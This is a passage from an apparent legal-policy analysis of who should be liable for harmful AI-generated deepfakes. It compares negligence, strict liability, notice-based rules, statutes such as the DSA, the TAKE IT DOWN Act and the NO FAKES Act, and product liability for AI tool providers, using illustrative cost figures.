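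Courts could deal with this by awarding each victim 40% of the loss. Alternatively, they could follow Dixon and ask what grounds the page's operator had for their belief. An operator who checked nothing and had no other reason to trust the clip had no grounds, whatever a check would have found. This is harsher than ordinary negligence on people who pass on content without thinking, but it preserves the incentive to check synthetic content, even though every such check is imperfect.

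### The news page with a check

The news page from the earlier example earns $4 an item and causes an average of $5 of harm per item if it checks nothing. A check costs $1 an item and catches 60% of the fakes, so it prevents 0.6 × $5 = $3 of expected harm.

The American judge Learned Hand gave the usual test for negligence in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. Reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The check costs $1 per item and prevents $3 of harm, so a page that skips it is negligent. The check still misses 40% of the fakes, which leaves 0.4 × $5 = $2 of harm per item for the victims to bear under a negligence rule.

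Under strict liability, the page would also run the check, because spending $1 saves it $3 in damages. It would then pay the remaining $2 and still earn $1.

| Rule | What the page does | Page keeps, per item | Victims lose, per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Posts without checking | $4 | $5 |
| Negligence | Checks, then posts | $3 | $2 |
| Strict liability | Checks, then posts | $1 | $0, after damages |

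These figures don't include the $240 a month the page loses by no longer posting the 60 fakes. They are also based on the assumptions that the check never flags a genuine item, that every victim of a careless page collects compensation, and that courts know what the check costs and how well it works.

On those assumptions, the page takes the same care and posts the same items under negligence as under strict liability, and the page and its victims together are $1 an item better off than if the page closed. The rules differ only in who bears the $20,000 a month of harm that no reasonable check would have prevented. Shavell's argument about activity is therefore no longer a reason to prefer strict liability for this page.

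The choice between negligence and strict liability still matters for less profitable pages. With the check, an item costs $3 in total, $1 for the check and $2 for the harm that remains. A page that earns $2.50 an item therefore costs more than it earns, but under negligence it pays only for the check, so it keeps $1.50 an item and stays open. In general, pages that earn between $1 and $3 an item stay open under negligence and close under strict liability.

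Supporters of the defence can reply that some of those pages ought to stay open, because readers often get more from news than a page earns from advertisers and subscribers. If each genuine item on the $2.50 page is worth another $1 to readers who pay nothing for it, and one item in 100 is fake, the extra value averages about $0.99 an item. The page is then worth about $3.49 an item against costs of $3, yet strict liability would close it. Neither a court nor the page could measure the extra value with much confidence. But news is easy to copy and hard to charge for, so that value is probably considerable for some pages, though it is close to nothing for a page that recycles celebrity clips.

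Negligence also requires less care when the expected harm is smaller, so small-scale sharing needs no special exemption. If someone forwards a clip to 20 relatives and the expected harm is five cents, reasonable care does not require a $1 check.

Its weak point is again that it depends on what the relay knows about its sources. In the earlier example, one feed had 1.8% fakes and the other 0.2%. Expected harm from the worse feed is $9 an item. Checking cuts this to $3.60, but the $1 check brings the total to $4.60, so the page should drop the feed. Expected harm from the better feed is only $1 an item. A $1 check would prevent only 60 cents of that harm, so the page should post those items unchecked. Running only the better feed, unchecked, leaves the page and its victims together $15,000 a month better off, compared with $10,000 if the page checks everything from both feeds.

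A court that asks only whether the defendant checked the item would therefore excuse a page that carefully checked items from a terrible feed and condemn one that sensibly skipped the check on a good feed. The Canadian emphasis on a proper system suits relays better, because choosing sources is part of the system. But it requires the court to judge how a whole business runs to decide a claim about one video.

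### Statutes and court rulings

Minnesota tried a carelessness standard for election deepfakes and soon abandoned it. The 2023 statute made it a crime to disseminate a deepfake shortly before an election if the person "knows or reasonably should know" that it is one, the person shown has not consented, and the purpose is to injure a candidate or influence the result. An amendment, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *Minnesota House Bill 4772*, replaced "reasonably should know that" with "acts with reckless disregard about whether" from 1 July 2024. The current statute, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes as *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, keeps the amended wording and sets a maximum of 90 days in jail or a $1,000 fine for an ordinary first offence. Someone who passes on a deepfake and was merely careless about its origin no longer commits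 the crime.

Other states also require more than carelessness. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office (2024) reported in a June survey that Arizona's election-deepfake law requires knowledge, and Colorado's requires knowledge or reckless disregard. Minnesota's separate crime of spreading sexual deepfakes does use "knows or reasonably should know", but the phrase applies to whether the person shown consented (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes).

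The election law has reached a federal appeals court in a case about a reposted parody. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a political commentator, posted an AI-generated video of Kamala Harris with a parody label. Elon Musk shared it on X without the label, and Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator, reshared Musk's unlabelled post. Kohls and Franson sued to stop the state from enforcing the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* reports that the Eighth Circuit refused a preliminary injunction on 9 February 2026. The court held that Kohls had no standing to sue, because a video with a parody label is not a deepfake under the statute. Franson had standing, because the law arguably covered her unlabelled repost, but she had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

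On the court's reading, the law does not cover the maker of the video but may cover someone who passes it on, because the label was lost along the way. But the case does not test the reasonable-mistake defence, because Franson never claimed that the video had fooled her. She said that she shares videos of politicians for comic or satirical effect. The opinion quotes the 2023 wording and describes the later amendments as changing only the timing and the penalties, so someone who read only the opinion would wrongly think that carelessness is still enough for a conviction. The oversight probably made no difference to Franson, since the overlooked change narrowed the crime and could hardly explain why she sued late.

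The newer wording mattered more in a separate challenge by X Corp. According to FindLaw, Judge Provinzino ruled that X had shown no injury and was unlikely to act with reckless disregard. A platform that carries millions of posts without looking at them might well be careless under a "should know" standard. The appeals court has since refused to rehear the Kohls case, which is on hold for possible coordination with X's, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

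Kohls's case also produced an accidental example of relaying. Minnesota's attorney general filed a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a professor who had used ChatGPT, and it cited a journal article that did not exist. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute recounts that the judge excluded the declaration and reminded the attorney general of his "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to validate what he files. She suggested that a reasonable inquiry might now include asking witnesses whether they had used AI and how they had checked the results. Asking takes little effort, and a citation can be looked up without an AI detector. The only penalty was the loss of the evidence, which is far milder than damages.

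A Beijing court stated a broader rule than it needed to decide the case. A user had made AI-generated videos claiming that a livestreaming host, who had died, relied on pills and alcohol to work, and the host's agency sued. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports that the court ruled for the agency in March, ordered an apology and compensation, and held that users of AI must verify the authenticity of AI-generated content before they publish it. The user had also failed to label the videos or cite sources. MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* (2026) adds that the defendant had tried to use AI authorship as a defence.

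The ruling is weak evidence about people who only pass videos on, because the defendant made the videos. Anyone who asks an AI system for a video about a real person knows that the system may invent things, and so knows there is something to verify, but a person who receives the finished video may not know that AI was involved. A ruling by the Beijing Internet Court is slightly more relevant. *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* (Cao, 2026) reports that the court held two companies liable for a drama with an actress's face swapped in. One of them ran a platform on which the drama also appeared, though Cao describes both companies as having used the face-swapping technology.

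American courts have a much older rule for relays, the wire-service defence. It began in *Layne v. Tribune Co.* (1933), when defamation law still generally held publishers strictly liable. The Florida Supreme Court ruled that a newspaper was not liable merely for reprinting an apparently authentic dispatch from a reputable news agency, unless it had been careless or reckless in doing so. Courts that accept the defence usually set four conditions. The newspaper must have

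1. taken the story from a reputable agency,
2. not known that it was false,
3. had no reason to suspect this from the story itself, and
4. printed it without substantial change.

This defence saves newspapers from repeating an agency's checks. If a story takes $100 of telephone calls to verify and 500 newspapers print it, the agency can verify it once for $100, while the newspapers would spend $50,000 checking it separately. The victim can still sue the agency, which is identifiable and can usually pay damages. A newsroom that runs a synthetic video from an established agency could make a good argument for the same protection, but not if it took the video from a stranger's account, because the defence depends on the source's reputation.

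### Fixed checking duties

What counts as "reasonable" can change, and an outlet cannot always find out what is required by copying its competitors. In a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for barges lost in a gale because their tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios. A court could likewise decide that newsrooms should have been checking for signed records of origin before most of them started. An outlet that guesses wrong loses the defence and owes damages for every fake it misses, so a cautious one may pay for pointless checks or drop items that are probably genuine. Legislators can remove the guesswork by replacing "reasonable" with a list of required checks.

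China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to attach visible labels and embed hidden ones, and require platforms to check uploaded files for the hidden ones. China Daily describes a further duty to put prominent warnings on content that is confirmed or suspected to be AI-generated. The warning depends on the evidence. A platform labels a file as synthetic if the metadata identifies it as such, and as possibly synthetic if the metadata does not but the uploader declares it. If there is neither a metadata mark nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it labels the file as suspected synthetic content. Users must declare AI involvement when they publish, but someone who reposts a fake without recognising it would not know to declare it.

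India's final rules took effect on 20 February 2026 and kept the 2025 draft's requirement that large social platforms ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and verify the answers. The platforms must also label the synthetic content they identify. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content has failed in its due diligence and risks losing its legal immunity for users' posts. These duties are only partly fixed, because the technical measures must be "appropriate" and someone has to decide what that means.

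California's AB 853 is the most mechanical of these laws. It will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to keep provenance data and show it to users. They need only check for data in a widely adopted standard format, and if they find none, they have nothing more to do. The state can seek $5,000 for each violation, with each day counted separately.

All three regimes concentrate on platforms. The news page in the example would be too small for California's law and would probably fall outside India's, so a court would still judge it by the applicable general standard. None of the three regimes guarantees that following the list protects a platform from a victim's claim. American courts usually treat compliance with a statute as evidence of care, but not as proof.

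A legislature could go further and make the list a safe harbour, but its contents would then matter a great deal. Suppose the list requires relays only to look for embedded marks, which costs five cents an item and catches 20 fakes in 100. That check is well worth doing because it prevents $1 of harm an item. But the news page would then have no reason to buy the $1 check that catches 60 in 100. It would keep $3.95 an item while its victims lost $4, which is slightly worse overall than if it had closed.

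Dickinson gives reasons to expect such lists to be poor. Legislators lack the detailed, local and fast-changing information they would need, so they codify answers too early. Procedure makes the rules slow to update, and large companies have the strongest incentive to shape them. A list built around today's marking formats would suit companies that already read those formats, and makers of fakes would learn to use tools that leave no marks. But general negligence law might take years to produce a ruling on any particular check, and small relays would have to guess whether they needed it. Making the list a minimum would limit both problems. A relay that skipped a listed check would automatically be careless, but one that ran them all would still have to act on other warning signs.

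### A supplier's guaranty

American food and drug law offers another way to protect people who take care over what they pass on, by asking them for a document. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it a crime to ship adulterated or misbranded goods across state lines, and the basic offence requires neither knowledge nor carelessness. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers, repackaged them and shipped them under its own label, without proof that he knew anything was wrong.

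A clause in the same Act, 21 U.S.C. 333(c)(2), spares a seller those penalties if it holds a signed guaranty that the goods are not adulterated or misbranded. The seller must have received the goods in good faith from a supplier who resides in the United States and whose name and address are on the guaranty. Giving a false guaranty is itself an offence, except for someone who relied on a similar guaranty from their own supplier. Liability can therefore pass back along the chain until it reaches someone without a guaranty. The clause protects only against criminal penalties, so the government can still seize the goods.

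A guaranty clause for synthetic content would make relays strictly liable for harm unless they held a signed guaranty that the item was genuine. A court would examine the guaranty instead of deciding which checks were reasonable. This resembles the wire-service defence, except that the relay relies on a signed guaranty rather than the source's reputation. Strict liability also encourages relays to obtain guaranties by contract, but a news page with such a contract still has to pay the victim if the agency that supplied the item goes bankrupt. Under a guaranty clause, the victim bears that loss.

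Protecting relays that buy guaranties gives them a reason to prefer cheap guarantors to good ones. A shell company with no assets could sell guaranties for ten cents an item, and a page that bought them would keep $3.90 an item while its victims sued a company that could not pay. The good-faith condition would rule out the crudest of these arrangements, and a legislature could also require guarantors to carry insurance. A signed provenance record would not be enough, because C2PA's signatures identify who vouched for the statements in a file but do not commit the signer to pay anyone if those statements are false.

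Most food suppliers are businesses that expect to sell again, but many sources of news footage are not. Someone who films a flood on a phone and posts it under a pseudonym is unlikely to sign a guaranty. Under a guaranty clause, a newsroom could safely run an agency's pictures of the flood, but it would run the phone clip at its own risk.

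## The case for liability only after knowledge or notice

If a newsroom were liable only for what it knew or had been told, it could run the phone clip of the flood without a guarantee. The law has long treated booksellers in much the same way, and most of the rules for online platforms build on that approach.

### Publishers and distributors

American defamation law has separate rules for repeating a defamatory statement and for merely delivering it. Both appear in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law that courts often follow, and are reproduced in a handout by Yale Law Tech (2021). Under section 578, anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if they had originally published it. Under section 581, someone who "only delivers or transmits" it is liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that it is defamatory. A person has reason to know something if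 they already have information from which a reasonably intelligent person would infer it, and they have no duty to look for more. A Minnesota court, in *Church of Scientology of Minnesota v. Minnesota State Medical Ass'n Foundation*, explained that section 581 protects libraries and sellers of books and magazines.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York gave an early online service the same protection. CompuServe carried a daily newsletter that allegedly called a rival's product a "start-up scam". The newsletter's publisher uploaded each issue directly, and subscribers could read it at once, so CompuServe had no chance to review it. The court compared CompuServe to a library or newsstand and relied on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene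 books whether or not they knew what was in them. The Supreme Court reasoned that booksellers who had to inspect every book would stock fewer, leaving the public with less to read.

In these cases the victim has to prove what the distributor knew, which is hard. Cubby's side argued that somebody had warned CompuServe about possible hacking by people connected with the rival product. The court found this warning irrelevant because it gave CompuServe no information about the newsletter's contents. In *Osmond v. EWAP, Inc* (1984), a California Court of Appeal case, the claimant had bought two films to prove that the carton carried a defamatory statement, but had no evidence that anyone at the seller knew about the carton or doubted the statement. The trial court decided for the seller without a trial.

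The older common-law defence of innocent dissemination is less generous. According to *Defence of Innocent Dissemination at Common Law*, a Canadian text, it protects distributors only if they acted in the ordinary course of business, did not know of the libel or any warning sign of it, and were not negligent in failing to know. The last condition makes it close to the reasonable-mistake defence.

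The news page that reposts videos does not fit the bookseller's rule well. It picks each item and presents it to its readers, so under section 578 it has repeated the statement. Supporters of a knowledge rule would have to extend section 581 to people who choose what they pass on. They can fairly argue that a bookseller with enough time could read every book in the shop, whereas someone can watch a synthetic video 20 times and still not learn where it came from. Opponents can reply that the page, unlike CompuServe, can decline a clip it has no grounds to trust.

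### The EU's hosting rule

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies a knowledge rule to hosts, meaning companies that store what their users upload. Under *Article 6*, a host is not liable for a user's illegal content if it does not know about the content or removes it "expeditiously" on finding out. In a claim for damages, the host also loses this protection if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent.

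Users can give a host this knowledge by sending a notice. According to a commentary on *Article 16*, which governs notices, a notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from it "without a detailed legal examination". The sender has to explain why the content is illegal and where to find it. A host can also learn of illegal content through its own investigations, according to a recital to the Act that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. General awareness that users post illegal content does not count as knowledge.

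The host needs to know that the content is illegal, and AI-generated content usually isn't. A notice that only identifies a video as AI-generated therefore gives the host no reason to act. If the host honestly misjudges a borderline case, it keeps its protection as long as the illegality was not apparent. Even a host that loses protection is liable only if some other law makes it so. Article 6 does not specify who has to prove what the host knew, which presumably leaves the question to national courts. It also does not protect the news page, though it does protect a social network the page posts through.

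### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Since 19 May 2026, the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent. They must do so within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies they know of. The person shown, or a representative, must sign the request, identify the image, give contact details and briefly state a good-faith belief that the publication was not consensual. The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency that enforces this duty, says it covers images "real or fake". The platform does not have to work out whether AI made the picture, because the only relevant fact is consent, which the person shown knows about better than anyone.

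A platform that fails to comply "reasonably" with a removal request faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC must prove the failure, but not that the platform knew anything beyond the request itself. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, but it does not penalize false requests or give the person who posted the image a procedure for objecting. If one ignored request in 100 led to the full penalty, ignoring a request would cost $531 on average. Few individual posts are worth that much to a platform, so a cautious one will grant almost any request that looks valid.

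The Act also makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" such images, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. For authentic pictures of adults, it is enough that the publisher reasonably should have known that the person expected privacy. The clause on AI forgeries of adults requires that the person did not consent but does not say whether the publisher has to know that, so the courts will have to decide whether "knowingly" also applies to the lack of consent.

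Enforcement has been fairly gentle so far. The ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) reports that the FTC sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Meta, TikTok and X shortly before the deadline. According to Newsroom America, it sent warning letters to a dozen websites on 20 May. In its template for such a letter, the FTC objects that the site has no removal process but adds that this is not "a formal determination" of a violation. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still asked the public to report platforms that missed the 48-hour limit. Nobody can be sure what counts as a valid request or reasonable compliance until a case reaches a court.

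The removal duty applies to services that give users a forum for their own content, as Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains. A website that publishes only clips its staff have chosen would probably not be covered, though the criminal provision could still apply to the staff.

### The NO FAKES Act

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would give everyone a right to control realistic computer-generated replicas of their voice and appearance, including replicas that aren't intimate images. It would make people liable for distributing these replicas without permission.

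Under the bill, a platform that hosts users' uploads would be liable only if it had received a proper notice or a court order, or had wilfully avoided receiving one. Any other relay, including the news page, would be liable only if it actually knew, or wilfully avoided knowing, both that the item was a replica and that the person had not agreed to it. Even then, a relay would escape liability if it removed the item as soon as it could after finding out. Because knowledge is a condition of liability, the victim would probably have to prove it.

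Damages would start at $5,000 per work for an individual and $25,000 for most companies, and could reach $750,000 for a platform that had made no good-faith effort to comply. A platform that had registered an agent to receive notices and reasonably believed an item was not a replica would still owe the victim's actual losses if it was wrong. Labelling an item as AI-generated would not be a defence.

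Anyone who knowingly sent a false notice would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the facts in good faith would count as knowing. The person who posted the item could object by counter-notice, an option missing from earlier versions of the bill. But Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) notes that a counter-notice would require a signature witnessed in person by a notary, while the complainant needs only an ordinary signature. Someone who filmed a real event anonymously would have to reveal their identity to defend the footage.

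The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, though the House committee had not yet taken it up (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz, who had introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, blocked the bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

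### Section 230

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act (1996) makes knowledge mostly irrelevant to liability. It bars treating any "provider or user" of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The word "user" extends this protection beyond platforms to individuals who repost things.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protects a service even after a victim has complained. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court extended this protection to a woman who had reposted someone else's article on internet newsgroups, allegedly after a warning that it was false. Anyone relying on the section has to show that the content came from someone else, but not that they honestly believed it. A news page in the US could therefore repost someone else's defamatory deepfake, ignore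 the victim's letters and still have a good defence. The page would be responsible for a defamatory caption it wrote itself, and courts are still working out how the section applies to AI summaries.

Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law or intellectual property law. The NO FAKES Act uses the intellectual property exception by declaring its new right to be intellectual property.

### What notice adds

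The best argument for a knowledge rule is that someone other than the relay often already knows whether the content is fake. A woman who appears in a fake video knows at once that she never said those words. A detection tool may miss the fake, and the staff of the page that shared it almost certainly don't know. She can email them about that one video, so nobody has to examine the thousands of items that nobody objects to.

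Notice also makes a claim easier to prove, because the victim can keep a dated copy of her message. A relay that reads the message and leaves the video up can no longer say that it was fooled.

The news page example shows how much this could be worth. The page has 100 fakes a month at $500 of harm each, and its $1 check catches 60 of them. Suppose somebody reports every fake the check misses, each report costs the sender and the page $25 in total, and the page then removes the item. The table gives the page's monthly earnings minus all harm and costs.

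| Precaution | Half of the harm comes after the report | A tenth of the harm comes after the report |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Reports only | $12,500 | −$7,500 |
| Checks only | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Checks and reports | $19,000 | $11,000 |

Reports alone do better than checks alone when harm builds up slowly, because they cost $2,500 instead of $10,000, but they achieve very little when most of the harm happens in the first few hours. In both cases the page and its victims do best with checks and reports together, but a page that is liable only after notice has no reason to pay for the checks. The figures are therefore much stronger evidence for a duty to act on notice than for making it the only duty.

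### Harm before notice

In a Romanian case, an anonymous user of a marketplace run by Russmedia posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads* reports that a court awarded her €7,000 but an appeal court reversed the award because Russmedia was only a host.

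The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) then held that the liability protection for hosts does not exempt a marketplace from data-protection law. Before publishing an advertisement that contains sensitive personal data, the operator must check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent, and must normally refuse the advertisement otherwise. The photographs in this case were real, but the same check would work for deepfakes because it does not depend on how the picture was made. EU Law Analysis (2025) notes disagreement over how far the judgment applies beyond its facts. If courts apply it broadly, EU platforms will have to act before receiving notice in many of the cases that matter most to victims.

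Notice works worst against fraud. The Canadian who lost money to the fake Mark Carney could not have reported a video that seemed genuine, and Carney may never have seen it. Even a victim who knows about a fake has to find everyone who passed it on. If 40 pages run the same clip, she must write to all 40, and she bears any loss that occurs before their operators read her messages.

### False notices and doubtful ones

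Anyone can report a genuine video as fake, and a politician recorded taking a bribe has a strong reason to. Suppose people report 80 of the news page's 100 fakes and also falsely report 1% of its 9,900 genuine items. The page then receives 179 reports a month, of which 80 are right. A report raises the chance that an item is fake from 1% to about 45%, so it is valuable evidence, but the page's operator still doesn't know whether the item is fake.

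If half of a fake's harm is still to come, leaving a reported item up causes about $112 of harm on average (45% of $250). The item has already earned most of its $4, so a page that might have to pay will remove everything anyone reports. It would then lose 99 genuine items a month, and these would be items somebody wanted removed rather than a random selection. Studies of copyright takedowns have also found many mistaken notices.

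The TAKE IT DOWN Act mostly avoids this problem because it is concerned with consent, although people can also lie about that. The Digital Services Act sets a higher bar, which protects the bribery video but may also protect a convincing fake of the same scene. A host cannot recognise the illegality without knowing whether the video is real. The NO FAKES Act would deter false notices with penalties, but an anonymous or overseas complainant may never pay them.

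A court could instead treat a credible report as a reason to investigate. The page would have to ask its source for the original file or the name of whoever filmed the clip, and could keep the clip up if it got a convincing answer. This would keep more genuine footage online, but courts would again have to decide what a reasonable relay would have done, which supporters of a knowledge rule had hoped to avoid.

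### Preferring not to know

If only knowledge creates liability, a relay may decide not to learn. For example, a page that owes nothing without a detection tool might find that every alert is evidence against it once it buys one. A manager trying to keep costs down would not buy the tool, and might also stop staff from asking suppliers awkward questions.

The usual legal reply is wilful blindness, which treats someone who deliberately avoids a fact as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must have believed the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The company in that case had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to look for relevant patents without mentioning the copying. The NO FAKES Act does not define wilful avoidance, so courts would probably borrow these conditions.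 The Act does provide that voluntarily using a tool to remove content does not by itself give the user actual knowledge of a violation, which removes one excuse for ignorance.

Wilful blindness would cover a page that deleted complaints unread, or one that received a detailed letter from the person in a video and told its staff not to look into it. Under *Global-Tech*, it would not cover a page that never checked anything, even if that was reckless. The owner may know that one item in 100 is fake, but that does not make it highly probable that any particular item is.

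The Restatement's "reason to know" standard covers more cases, because the relay need not have avoided anything on purpose. A page that posted a clip with another company's AI watermark visible in the corner would be liable even if nobody on the staff had thought about what the mark meant. But this standard also applies to one item at a time. The page in the example took half of its items from a feed in which 1.8% were fake. Suppose it removes each of those 90 fakes as soon as somebody complains, which halves the harm. Its victims still lose $22,500 a month from that feed, more than the $20,000 the page earns from it. After a few months of complaints, the owner would know that the feed was bad. But fewer than one in 50 of its items is fake, so the owner would have no reason to know that the next one was, and could keep using the feed without being liable.

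## The case for holding makers and tool providers liable instead

The news page can keep using a bad feed because its owner does not know which clips are fake. Whoever generated those clips did know, and the company that supplied the tool knows that all of the tool's output is synthetic. One response is to exempt relays and hold makers and tool providers liable instead, because the content's origin is certain only where it is made.

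Another argument is that marking AI-generated items when they are made costs less than checking for them later. In the running example, one item in 100 is fake, so a page has to check 100 items, at $1 each, to examine one fake. If 40 pages do this, they spend $4,000 for every fake that reaches all of them. A tool provider can mark its output without searching for fakes. If marking costs one cent an item, and one item in 1,000 does harm, providers spend $10 for each harmful fake. These figures are invented too, but marking would still be cheaper if the $10 estimate were 100 times too low.

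However, a tool provider that knows an image is synthetic usually cannot tell whether the user wants it for a birthday card or for blackmail. The maker knows the purpose and is therefore the most obvious person to blame, but makers are often hard to find.

### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts its duties on the people who supply and use AI systems. For synthetic content, it divides them like this:

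| Role | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | Mark output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as synthetic | Tools that only assist with standard editing; output that only machines will process |
| Deployer, for deepfakes | Tell people that the content is artificial | Evidently artistic or satirical works need only a disclosure that does not spoil them |
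| Deployer, for text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest | Label the text as AI-generated | Text that someone has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |
| Private person using AI for purely personal purposes | None | |
| Relay | None | |

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, except that the marking duty applies to older tools from 2 December. Nobody has to label content they generated before August. According to the European Commission, a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special software. A spell-check does not count as reviewing a text.

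Under paragraph 16 of the European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026, relays have no duty because they have no authority over the AI system that produced the content and so are not deployers. The Commission asks them to preserve existing marks and encourages them to help people detect synthetic content where feasible. Paragraph 17 gives similar advice to others who distribute content professionally. It adds that labelling an item does not turn a relay into a deployer, so a broadcaster can label content without taking on new duties.

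Contracts can also impose duties on relays. The guidelines advise deployers with complicated distribution chains to have their partners agree to display the label. An advertising agency that makes a deepfake of an actor could require this of every site that runs the advertisement, but it has no contract with a stranger who copies and reposts it.

The Act's personal-use exemption covers many people who first post a deepfake, but not those who regularly earn money from their deepfakes. In principle the Act covers foreign deployers who direct their output at the EU or post deepfakes on the open internet, but a regulator would struggle to fine an anonymous account abroad. The Act gives people shown in deepfakes no claim for damages, so they have to rely on other law.

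### Product liability for tool providers

In *Deepfake Liability*, Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) propose that victims of sexual deepfakes in the US sue AI companies under product liability law. They reject suing the makers, who are numerous and usually anonymous, and many of whom are teenagers without money or operators of foreign bots. They also reject suing platforms, because Section 230 protects them. AI companies are much easier to find, can afford to pay, and can change the tools.

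Their argument against suing individuals is stronger for makers than for people who share fakes. They treat both groups as too numerous to pursue, but concede that the person who spread an image may be easier to identify, because sharing happens in front of other people.

To win, a victim would have to show that the tool was defective and that the company owed her a duty of care. Courts usually call a design defective if it lacks a safety measure that would have been worth its cost. By that test, Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue, a tool is defective if anyone can use it to make sexual images of real people instantly, anonymously and untraceably. They suggest two kinds of safeguard:

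- The company can make such images traceable, for example by requiring accounts or embedding a watermark that identifies the user. Synthesia, which sells an AI video generator, already keeps a record of every video its customers make.
- It can keep identifiable people out of sexual images, for example by allowing users to make them only from written descriptions and not from an uploaded photograph. A written description might still produce a celebrity whose face the model has learned, but it is unlikely to produce a classmate.

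The company owes a duty of care to strangers whom it could foresee its product harming. The paper argues that no company can claim surprise after so many reports of schoolchildren making these images. A company might reply that the user did the harm, but the paper answers that someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is liable if a child fires it.

A victim who wins her case could claim either compensation for her loss or some of the company's profits. Those profits could be measured narrowly, as what the company saved by leaving out the safeguards, or broadly, as everything it earned from the unsafe product. The proposal includes the profits option partly because American courts are reluctant to compensate emotional harm without physical injury.

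This version of product liability is close to negligence, because a company that installs reasonable safeguards owes nothing for the fakes that get past them. The traceability requirement might then let the victim identify the person who made the image, but that person could be a 15-year-old with no money. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues put more weight on deterrence, expecting most casual makers to stop if somebody could identify them. That seems plausible for teenagers, but much less so for professional fraudsters, who would look for another tool.

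The proposal also covers only part of what relays pass on. It argues that courts are unlikely to recognise a duty of care over political deepfakes, because the harm to democracy falls on no particular person and political speech has strong constitutional protection. It expresses the hope that safeguards against sexual images will also make political fakes easier to trace.

### Obstacles to suing an AI company

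Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, examined how American law would treat harmful text from a language model. They thought Section 230 was unlikely to protect a model that composes new sentences, though a system that only quotes existing pages has a better claim. This gives companies an odd incentive, since a system may be immune if it repeats a dangerous passage word for word but lose that immunity if it tries to write something safer.

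A victim who gets past Section 230 must usually prove the defendant's state of mind. A private person suing for defamation has to show at least negligence, and a public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A model has no intentions, so courts have to look at the company. Its staff know that the model sometimes invents things about people, but courts have generally asked about the particular claim. That focus on the particular claim also helps the owner of the news page.

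A user's actions can also break the causal link between the company and the harm. Henderson and colleagues compare several prompts about an imaginary man, Brian Lee. The company may be liable if someone asks what crimes Lee has committed and the chatbot invents a robbery. But if a user asks for a story about a robbery by a man called Brian Lee, then forwards it without saying that it is fiction, the user, not the company, has defamed him. Using elaborate prompts to defeat a model's safeguards would also shift responsibility toward the user.

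The person who asked about Lee's crimes poses a problem for the view that liability belongs where content is made. That person knows that AI wrote the answer but may sincerely believe it. Both the person and the company may then escape liability, leaving nobody liable for the false answer. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes can change this, because a user who has read it has reason to doubt the answer before passing it on. But the warning stays on the chatbot's page, so someone who receives the copied text from the user doesn't see it.

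Product liability avoids some of these problems because it concerns design. Courts had not applied it to pure speech when Henderson and colleagues wrote. They cite a case in which the publisher of a mushroom encyclopaedia was not liable for presenting a deadly species as edible. But Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues report that in 2025 a federal court in Florida treated the Character.AI chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in the app. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for medically recognised psychological harm, but not for damage to reputation alone.

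### The Grok lawsuits

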